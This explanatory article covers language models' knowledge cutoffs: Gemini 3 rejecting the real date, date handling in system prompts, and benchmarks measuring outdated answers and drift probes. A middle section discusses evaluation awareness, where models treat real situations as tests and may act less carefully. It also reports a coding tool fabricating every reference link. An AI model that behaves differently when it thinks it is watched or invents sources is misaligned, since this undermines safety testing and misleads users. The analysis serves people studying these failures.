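The best-known case came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that he tried Gemini 3 the day before its release. In his own account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model denied that it was 2025 and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it. He showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries. It answered that they were fakes made with generative AI and cited small details in Google image search thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he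 turned it on, the model looked up the date and acknowledged that it was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it apologized.

Karpathy suspected that he had received an early version with an outdated system prompt. That may explain his conversation, but the newsletter writer Alice Blair soon encountered a similar problem with a system prompt that correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI. According to the summary that Google displays to users, the model's reasoning placed this date in the future and treated her article as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because of the existence of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. In another conversation, its reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 itself did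 not exist.

The reply to Blair contained ordinary editing suggestions and no sign of these doubts, but the error could still have affected the work. The model's stated aims were "flow, clarity, and internal consistency", which are sensible for a short story, but a news editor also has to ask whether the claims are true.

Search did not always convince a model of the current date. In February 2026, a user tried Gemini 3 Pro on everyday questions with search turned on and read the reasoning summaries. When asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it had first taken search results with 2026 dates and references to Vice President JD Vance for satire or an alternate reality. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as hypothetical. For a question about the events of 2026, it considered a faulty system clock,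 a request for predictions and some kind of testing mode. In one summary, it treated the correct date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. Nearly all of the final answers were reasonable, so the main drawback was the time and text the model spent on a problem that did not exist.

*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who was converting a website with Google's coding tool and accepted its offer to add references on a recent war. The tool invented every link. The model's explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The consumer version of Gemini gave the same user several current, working links.

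These are individual reports, so they show that the error occurs but not how often. The reasoning summaries are also an imperfect record of what determined an answer. Still, several people independently described the same behavior. One of them, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, said it affected a substantial fraction of his sessions in the coding program Cursor.

### Why a correct date may look false

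A model with a January 2025 cutoff has read nothing about the following autumn. This gives it no reason to doubt that it is November 2025, because its training text would be the same whether the conversation took place in February or in November. The doubt has to come from somewhere else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where:

odds that the situation is real, after the evidence = odds before × p(evidence if real) / p(evidence if staged)

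Suppose training has left a model with odds of 1 to 99 that a conversation set after its cutoff is real. To reach even odds, it needs evidence that is 99 times as likely in a real conversation as in a staged one. Articles and photographs from the user are not such evidence, since anyone staging the conversation would supply them too. Search results are harder for a user to fake, which may be why they ended Karpathy's argument. But they also count for little if the model thinks the search tool is staged too. In that case, the model's bad prior odds decide what it concludes.

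The simplest explanation for why models name the wrong year is that nobody told them the date. Good evidence supports this, since tanaikech's script could use the right year once given the date. A missing date cannot explain the cases in which the model rejected a correct date in its prompt.

Blair's explanation is that Google trained the model too heavily on artificial tests. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Many of these tasks use invented scenarios and documents. The model may have scored better when it recognized them as tests, and training would then have strengthened its habit of assuming it was being tested. Blair reports that Gemini 3 often put the probability of being in a simulated environment above 99%. When she gave it a casual coding task, its estimates of the probability that it was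 being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%.

These numbers fit her explanation, but they don't directly show what causes the model's behavior. She also found that the model could reproduce the "canary string" of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Researchers put this unusual sequence of characters into test files so that developers can find the files and keep them out of training data. The model's ability to reproduce it suggests that Gemini 3 was trained on some test material. But the string could also have come from web pages that quote it, and training on text about tests is different from being rewarded for recognizing them. Only Google could check the explanation properly, by comparing versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

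Some users instead suspect that the model's disbelief comes from training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document so that a model that reads it carries them out. Training a model to resist such attacks might also make it suspicious of surprising but true search results. This is plausible and would explain why the model talks of tricks and fakes, but nobody has published evidence for it in this case.

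Pre-training may also teach a model to distrust later dates. The training text cannot contain genuine reports of what happened after the cutoff, so passages set in later years are forecasts, plans or fiction. A model could learn to read any later date as a sign of one of these, even though every real conversation after release takes place after the cutoff. This explanation is also untested. If it is right, the remedy may be fairly simple. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a model names by changing the years in its example conversations. A developer could likewise include conversations set months or years after the cutoff, with real dates in the prompt and an assistant that treats them as ordinary. It remains to be shown whether this would reduce suspicion as well as change the stated year.

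### Mistaking the present for a test

Doubts about the date become a safety problem when a model can do more than answer questions. Many models now run programs, send messages and change files on a user's behalf. How carefully such a system should act depends on what its actions can damage, and nobody gets hurt in a simulation. A simple rule for weighing a risky step is to take it only if

benefit > probability that the situation is real × harm if it is real

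Suppose the benefit is 5 and the harm 100, in any units. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the situation being real, the expected harm is 90 and the rule forbids the step. At 1%, in line with the figures Blair obtained, the expected harm is 1 and the rule permits it. The model's values are the same in both cases, and only its belief about whether the situation is real has changed. Actual models do not necessarily follow this rule, but any system that cares less about simulated damage than about real damage will be less careful when it mistakes reality for a simulation.

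Some readers of Blair's post argued the opposite, that a model that always thinks it is being tested will always behave well. This works if the model expects its examiners to be checking for misconduct, but not if it thinks the test is a puzzle to solve by any means or the conversation is fiction. Gemini 3's reasoning contained ideas of the second kind. The model called Blair's article "fictional" and treated other users' news as a forecasting exercise.

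A model's constant suspicion that it is being tested also makes real tests less useful. Developers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave once people rely on it. If the model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result does not predict its behavior in situations it believes are real. A model that suspects a test everywhere avoids this problem while the suspicion lasts. But one convincing search result can end the suspicion, as Karpathy found, and the developer may have no measurements of how the model behaves afterwards.

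### What developers tell models about the date

The system prompts Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps show how one developer has dealt with the problem. In the July 2024 prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), Anthropic gives the current date and a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, and tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from today. Later prompts also give both dates and present the gap between them as normal.

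| Date of prompt | Model | Reliable cutoff in the prompt | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Beginning of August 2025 | 6.5 |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 2.5 |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 2 |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 9 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). The model's knowledge still ends in January, but the November prompt lists Claude Fable 5.2 and other models that Anthropic released long after that.

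Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) also instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 unless it can search. This rule prevents the kind of flat denial that Karpathy met, but it also keeps the model from agreeing when a user tells it something true.

Anthropic addressed some events specifically instead of relying on the general rule. In the Opus 5 prompt, the company states that it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, to comply with American export controls, and restored it on July 1. It adds that these events came after the training data and instructs Claude not to deny that the suspension happened.

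An earlier example is the line about Donald Trump's inauguration, which also appeared in the prompt for Claude 4.6. Simon Willison, a programmer who studies these prompts, explains that without the line, the model would have denied that Trump was president, because its knowledge was out of date and it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. The line was dropped from the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was a year after the inauguration.

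Published prompts give only a partial view. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search. Users claim to have extracted prompts from Google's models. One of these unofficial copies, *Gemini 3 Pro*, tells the model to follow the current date in its search queries and ends the instruction with "Remember it is 2025." If the copy is accurate, Google had noticed the problem. The reminder would have become false on January 1, 2026, unless someone edited it.

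There is little evidence on whether later models handle the date better, only scattered reports by users. No systematic test has put the same questions to successive models. Newer training data has removed some specific errors, such as those about Trump's presidency, but the export-control notice shows that Anthropic still expected similar errors from a model with a two-month-old cutoff. Google's replacement of Gemini 3 Pro Preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro brought no newer data, since Google's *Panduan Developer Gemini 3* lists the same cutoff for the new model.

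## How fast accuracy falls as the world changes

As a model's knowledge ages, its accuracy falls faster on some tasks than on others. It may name the wrong football coach soon after its cutoff and still judge the tone of a restaurant review correctly years later. Temporal degradation is the measured fall in a model's performance on material newer than its training data. Measuring it takes care, because the test questions change along with the world.

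### Separating outdated knowledge from harder questions

The obvious method is to give a model questions from successive months and plot its accuracy. *NeoQA* (2025) includes such a test, with 2,208 multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes published between June 2022 and September 2024. All the models, including a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a reported cutoff of December 2023, did worse on later quizzes. Because every model showed the decline, the researchers attribute most of it to missing knowledge. But harder quizzes would also have lowered every model's score, and the researchers concede that the questions may have changed.

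For models from 2025 and 2026, the closest equivalents are the news questions in LLMLagBench and the financial questions in FinCutBench. Li and colleagues also gave the financial questions to models whose training data predates the later answers.

A stricter method keeps the test material fixed and varies the training data. Researchers train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One model's text ends before the test period, and the other's includes it. Both then take the same test, so its difficulty affects them equally. With perplexity P as the measure, the degradation in test month m is

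degradation(m) = (P of older model − P of newer model) / P of newer model

The method can change the result considerably. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to tell whether a politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100.

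| Training tweets | Score on 2015 tweets | Score on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The classifier trained on 2015 tweets scored 43 points lower on tweets from 2020. But those tweets were harder even for a classifier trained on tweets from the same year, which scored only 78.0. The 43 points therefore have two parts:

43.0 = (91.4 − 78.0) + (78.0 − 48.4) = 13.4 + 29.6

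Only the 29.6 points are due to the age of the training data. Testing a single classifier on both years would have overstated the degradation by almost half.

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot train a second GPT-5 on older text, so they often control for how hard the questions are by adding questions about facts that have not changed. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into those that have stayed the same since a model's cutoff, those that have changed, and those that are new. If a model answers questions about stable facts well and questions about changed facts badly, the change is probably the cause.

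This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. A question about the capital of France is a poor control for one about the coach of a second-division club. There may also be few control questions. In a preliminary comparison, *StreamingQA* (2022) reports that a model that could look up articles had an F1 score of 0.435 on questions whose answers might change and 0.494 on static ones, but static questions made up only about a tenth of the test sets.

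### The first measurements and how they have held up

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues made the fixed-test design well known in *Mind the Gap* (2021). They trained models with 287 million weights on news articles and scientific abstracts. The older models' training text ended in September 2017, while the newer models' text included documents from 2018 and 2019. They tested all the models on 24,000 other documents from those two years. The older models' perplexity was higher than the newer models' by 6% on one news collection, 8% on the abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. All three gaps widened month by month.

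Part of the variation comes from differences in the comparison models' training text. For the larger news collection, 35% of the newer model's training text came from the test period, compared with 6% for the smaller collection. The measured gaps between older and newer models therefore depend on how much recent text the newer model received, so they are not fixed rates of decay for news or science.

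Luu and colleagues later found that GPT-2's perplexity also rose with distance from the training period, fastest on Twitter and slowest in restaurant reviews. Performance usually falls more sharply on questions about events. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and a model still predicts most of them well, but answering a question about an event after the cutoff depends entirely on information the model lacks.

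Lazaridou and colleagues also reported that larger models degraded in the same way, and that a smaller model with recent text could outperform a model 60% larger without it. FinCutBench showed that recent commercial models still lose accuracy around their cutoffs, and making a model larger cannot supply text that was missing from its training data. Size may help a model retain facts that its training text mentions only a few times, but that is a different problem from the one Lazaridou and colleagues tested.

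Luu and colleagues' main finding was that degradation varies widely by task. Over five years, the loss ranged from about 40 points for politicians' tweets to about 1 point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. On Twitter data, models lost 7.7 points per time step when predicting political affiliation, but about 1 point when deciding whether a name belonged to a person, an organization or a place.

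Some of the accuracy lost on political tweets had little to do with language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, so a classifier that had learned the old proportions would make errors even if the language had stayed the same. Subject matter still makes a large difference in recent tests, but these losses don't show how much accuracy today's assistants would lose. Luu and colleagues trained each classifier on labeled examples from a single period, whereas an assistant usually gets the task as an instruction and has seen text from many years.

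### Old and new versions in the same training data

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data contains the current one. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) introduced evolveQA to measure this. They collected dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, along with the World Health Organization's reports of disease outbreaks. A language model found details that had changed, such as a storage limit, and wrote 922 questions about them.

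The correct answer to each question depends on the model's cutoff. For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, the researchers discarded every document published later and took the latest remaining value as correct, so the model loses no points for not knowing about later changes. Any errors come from confusing versions it could have read, or from documents its developer left out of the training data.

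Across 12 models, accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on these changing facts than on facts without competing versions. The form of the question made an even bigger difference. Models got 53% to 76% of the changing facts right in multiple choice, but only 12% to 51% when they had to write the answer. In 32% to 45% of cases, a model wrote an outdated answer and then chose the current one from a list.

Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models contain the newer fact but don't prioritize it. This fits the earlier example of the football club whose former coach appears more often in the corpus than the current one. The 32% to 45% figure probably overstates this hidden knowledge, though, because a model that guesses will sometimes pick the current answer by chance.

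Law poses a related problem, because an old rule is still the right answer to questions about the period when it applied. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents issued in Bangladesh between 1969 and 2025. The best of nine models averaged 68.5%. No model scored above 26.7% when it had to recognize that a rule in the prompt did not apply on the date asked about.

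The researchers say they chose models whose cutoffs cover the whole collection, but OpenAI states a 2024 cutoff for one of them, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of its errors may therefore come from missing documents rather than confusion between versions.

### Medical guidelines

In medicine, an outdated answer can lead to the wrong treatment. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench from clinical guidelines that the issuing organization had later revised. They turned each of 721 differences between an older version and the current one into a multiple-choice question. One option matched the current guideline, one matched the old one, and two were plausible but matched neither. The model could also answer "I don't know".

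The table's last column shows outdated answers as a share of the answers that matched either version. The other figures are percentages of all answers. In some rows they do not add up to 100 because some answers, mostly from OpenAI's models, were invalid.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither version | "I don't know" | Outdated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 14 |
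| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 19 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1 | 18.5 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 31.6 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 25.2 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.5 | 29 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 29 |
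| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 29 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.4 | 24.3 | 17.9 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 27.1 | 15.6 | 3.6 | 34 |

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, but it also gave the fewest outdated answers, because it declined more than a third of the questions. Declining may be the better behavior for a doctor who can look up the guideline. GPT-5 gave the current recommendation far more often, but about one in seven of its answers came from a superseded guideline.

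Accuracy fell roughly linearly from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which fits the thin coverage of recent months described earlier. But the questions differed from year to year, and the researchers had no matched set of unchanged recommendations for comparison, so the later questions may also have been harder.

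A model can know the current guideline without knowing when it took effect. When the question named the year of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The researchers also asked models to judge an old and a new recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. A correct model would accept the old one until the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 switched at the right point in under 4% of cases, and three smaller models never did. This would matter to a researcher who uses a model to judge whether a doctor followed the guidelines in force in 2015.

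Search tools brought only limited improvement. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that can search the medical literature. The baselines in this experiment are higher than those in the table above, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Search system | Accuracy on current guidelines | Accuracy on older guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
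| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also added web pages to the context, and the model answered incorrectly. The researchers blame the conflict between sources. One case can't show how often this happens, but the small gains show that access to medical literature is not enough by itself.

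### One reform with thousands of consequences

Guidelines and product limits change one at a time, but an administrative reform can change many facts at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, its smallest administrative units, with 3,321. A model that has learned of such a reform should be able to update every affected address. The reform left some provinces and wards unchanged, and *ViAdminShift* uses these as controls, which keeps the country and the kind of question the same.

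The researchers sorted the wards by whether the province had merged and whether the ward itself had changed. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform answered 73% to 91% of the questions correctly where neither had changed. Where both had changed, they got at most 1% right, and 88% to 95% of their answers were correct for the old map. Difficulty alone can hardly explain that contrast. But the control questions name the unit they are about, so a model can do well on them by repeating the name, without any knowledge of geography.

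At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew of the reform, meaning that they could name the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the reorganization. Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Many answers named just the old province and didn't mention any change. Adding only a month and year to the question raised accuracy to 100% for six models, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached just 20%.

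Across successive Claude models, a new fact can be slow to displace an old one. The four oldest of 13 models did not know of the reform, and these include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic says has reliable knowledge up to August 2025. The nine newer models knew of it, but seven of them named only the new province in at most 10% of their answers to plain questions. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so about half the time.

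Models' answers also depend on where the date appears. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and the month worked better. With this wording and reasoning turned on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A service that handles addresses should therefore put the date in the question.

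The hints also caused errors on units that had not changed. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on unchanged wards fell from 99% to 33% in one group of questions. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, placed some unchanged wards in a neighboring province after either hint. A test without unchanged wards as controls would have shown only the improvement on changed ones.

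Giving the models documents helped, but less when the documents disagreed. The small models answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when given a passage from after the reform. When they were also given an old passage, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding dates to the passages helped by at most 4 percentage points. The five models in this part of the study that already knew of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. They also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason they did better.

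This is one reform in one language, and it may be an extreme case. Hossain and colleagues, whose 2026 results *ViAdminShift* cites, tested four base models on changes of office holder. The older holder scored higher than the newer one, even though the model could still recall the newer one, in only 4% to 10% of the changes they kept for analysis.

### Why old answer keys favor outdated models

A benchmark's answer key reflects the world at a particular date. The SelfAware benchmark, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that repeats this outdated answer scores higher on that question than one that correctly answers India.

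Suppose a test has 1,000 questions whose answers can change, and 300 answers in the key are out of date. A model with perfect knowledge of the world on the day the key was written would score 100%, while one with perfect knowledge of today's world would score 70%, so a developer comparing them by score would choose the outdated model.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this effect in five widely used benchmarks. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers and compared these with the answer keys as of July 2025. The last two columns give the share of these questions on which a model's answer matched the current one but was marked wrong under the answer key.

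| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answers in the key | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

The newer model lost more points on every benchmark, as expected if it could give more current answers. But its figures may be inflated. On Natural Questions, 24.1% against 24.2% would mean that GPT-4o-mini could give the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key. The researchers used the same model to extract current answers from the web pages, so some answers may have matched because the same model produced both. The search method was right about 90% of the time in a manual check, so the other columns may also contain errors.

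Outdated passages can make the problem worse. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and when models were given the passage, their answers moved toward the old answer key. A model that relies on an outdated passage therefore scores higher on the benchmark even though its answers are less accurate about the current world.

Answers with several parts go out of date faster. If each item in a list has a 98% chance of still being correct, a list of ten has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being entirely correct, assuming the items change independently. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoids this by putting dates in its questions, such as which branches of a café chain opened between 2000 and 2024, so the answers should stay valid indefinitely. But such questions cannot test whether a model knows which branches are open today, which requires an answer key that someone keeps updating.

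### What decays fast and what hardly decays

Names and numbers become outdated fastest. In the tests by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity rose most quickly on proper nouns and numbers, and faster in articles about politics and sport than in those about lifestyle. The researchers also identified 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, including "Novichok" and "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's new prime minister. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) found that numbers and dates are also hard to correct by training models further on updated Wikipedia articles.

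How well a model keeps up also depends on how much people write about a change. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested models on who held a position, or which team an athlete played for, during a given period. Average scores were about 80 out of 100 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organizations. These questions concern the past, so they don't measure how accuracy falls after the cutoff. But a model that had too little text to learn an organization's last three chairs will probably miss the next one too.

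Medical guidelines change more slowly, and usually in steps. A recommendation may be right for years and then become wrong the day an organization publishes a revision. A low average rate of decay is therefore weak evidence that a particular answer is still safe to use.

Models' accuracy at judging the tone of a review hardly decays. GPT-2 lost only about a quarter of a point per year on Yelp ratings, where people kept using much the same words. Facts about completed events don't change, although a model may never have learned them. No model answering without extended reasoning scored above 37% on ListQA's questions, but these have fixed dates, so the low scores reflect poor recall rather than decay.

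A model can also still use new words after its cutoff if they appear in the text it is given. When one of the 287 new words first appeared in a news article, the older model's perplexity on it was 695. At the second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could take into account, and 2,719 if it was not.

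## Why outdated answers sound as confident as current ones

People who aren't sure who runs a company usually hesitate or say so. A language model's uncertainty can show in its wording or in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but neither reliably shows that an answer is outdated. The wording is unreliable because an old guideline is no harder to put into words than a new one. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* warns that a model may apply old medical guidance "with perfect fluency". The probabilities are unreliable because they reflect the training text, not the present state of the world.

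### What a model's probabilities measure

Researchers often summarize a model's uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of possible answer i. Entropy is low when one answer dominates and high when many are about equally likely.

When the training text of Llama-2-7B-Chat ended in September 2022, Tom Wolf had been governor of Pennsylvania for years. Suppose the model, asked who the governor is, gives his name a probability of 0.9 and one other name 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. Josh Shapiro's inauguration in January 2023 made Wolf the wrong answer but did not change the model's weights, so the same question still produces the same probabilities and the same entropy.

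Confabulated answers usually rest on less evidence than outdated ones. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model answered "Bilić" instead of "Jelavić". A model trained on little text about a club may assign similar probabilities to many Croatian surnames. If ten names were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. The model still outputs one of them, and the finished sentence looks just like the one about Wolf. A reader would need access to the probabilities to see the difference.

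### How confident outdated answers are in practice

Elbadry and colleagues measured confidence in six models using entropy, which is higher when a model is less confident. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. On average, the models were therefore less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones, but more confident in them than in invented ones.

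The difference in entropy between stale and correct answers is too small to identify stale answers reliably. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers, from 37% for Llama-3.1-8B to 72% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models were more confident in about 31% of stale answers than in the median correct answer. That figure would have been 50% if they had been equally confident in stale and correct answers, so entropy does help distinguish the two, but a user who trusted every low-entropy answer would still accept many outdated ones.

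These figures cover only answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain. Answers naming someone still in office at the cutoff, as Wolf was, may well be more confident, because the training text contains no reports of a successor taking over.

Asking the question several times doesn't solve the problem either. Semantic entropy, a common method for detecting invented answers, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. A confabulating model may give a new name each time, but Elbadry and colleagues explain that in stale recall the model tends to repeat the same outdated name, so the method rates the answer as reliable.

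### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a warning sign inside the model instead. They wrote 3,511 questions about their 1,342 facts, each with a year between 2010 and 2026. As a model starts to answer, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

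The h values are the activations. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on facts they had labeled as drifted or not drifted, then tested the probe on other facts. They did not change the language model.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fact that has not drifted. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

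A fact can drift only after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by detecting late years in the questions. The researchers therefore trained and tested it only on questions about years at least one year after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. The table shows the resulting scores and those of two measures of uncertainty on the same task.

| Model | Cutoff | Drift probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
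|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Three existing methods that read activations for signs of truth or uncertainty had an average AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the direction for drift is almost at right angles to those for correctness and uncertainty. When they removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trained a new drift probe, its AUROC differed from the original's by at most 0.001.

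The near-chance scores are weaker evidence against uncertainty measures than they seem, because the task was to detect whether a fact had changed, not whether the answer was wrong. These small models also get many unchanged facts wrong. Llama-2-7B gave 279 correct answers about unchanged facts and more than 1,700 wrong ones. High entropy on those wrong answers is a useful warning to the user, but this test counts it as a false alarm. The overlap in entropy between outdated and correct answers is better evidence that confidence fails as a warning.

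The models also seem to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed a related direction from the activations, none of 300 answers from Llama-2-7B changed, and fewer than 10% of answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did. Activations can apparently contain information about drift without making the answer sound less confident.

### What the probe may be reading

The training data of a model with a September 2022 cutoff cannot include reports of Shapiro's inauguration. If a probe detects that the governorship has changed, the signal must come from something else.

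One candidate is the kind of office. Football clubs change coaches often, while companies rarely change owners. Suppose a test contains 100 coaching posts, of which 80 have changed hands, and 100 companies, of which 20 have. A rule that scores every coaching post above every company knows nothing about any particular club. Yet a randomly chosen drifted fact beats a randomly chosen undrifted one in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half gives

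AUROC = 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80

These numbers are invented, but they show how much general knowledge about turnover could help. The year in the question would help further, even for years after the cutoff, because an office is more likely to have changed hands after four years than after one.

The best evidence against this explanation is a test in which Elbadry and colleagues asked pairs of models exactly the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The governorship of Pennsylvania, for example, had changed since Llama-2-7B's cutoff but not since Qwen-2.5-7B's. Across 12 pairs, the probability that the earlier model's score was higher ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. Because the office and the year were the same for both models, the researchers conclude that the probe detects the model's own state of knowledge.

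The test shows that the question alone does not determine the score. But each model had its own probe, fitted to labels that depended on that model's cutoff. A probe for Llama-2-7B could learn that questions about 2024 are risky, while a probe for Qwen-2.5-7B could learn that only questions about later years are. Such probes would produce the reported pattern without detecting anything about an individual fact. A baseline that used only the type of office, the year and the cutoff would show how much the activations add, but Elbadry and colleagues do not report one.

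The probe may still detect more than such a baseline could. Activations might reflect how long the last known holder had been in office, or how many former holders the model associates with the post. The researchers' experiments suggest the second. Adding the related direction to the activations made the outdated name less likely, but it also lowered the scores of correct answers. The researchers interpret the direction as a sign of competition between possible holders, not of staleness.

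Activations can also contain information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov (2026), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, each covering about 2,600 different entities. A probe could distinguish entities in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for entities it had not been fitted on. Pre-training usually mixes text from many years, so training order need not match chronological order. Still, the result makes it plausible that a probe could distinguish recently learned knowledge from older knowledge without any evidence that the world has changed.

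On this reading, the probe estimates the risk that a fact has changed, rather than detecting the change itself. Such an estimate can be useful. An experienced editor relies on a similar one when checking the name of a football coach more carefully than the name of a river. The probe would probably do worse on facts whose rate of change is harder to guess, such as medical guidelines. The tests covered four kinds of facts, all about who holds a post or owns a company, and used models with at most 9 billion weights and training text that ends by mid-2024. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to current commercial models.

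### Searching only when the probe gives a warning

A drift probe could be used to decide when to search. Elbadry and colleagues state that triggering searches with the drift signal achieves comparable accuracy with fewer searches. They give no figures for the accuracy or the number of searches saved, so the claim still needs to be tested.

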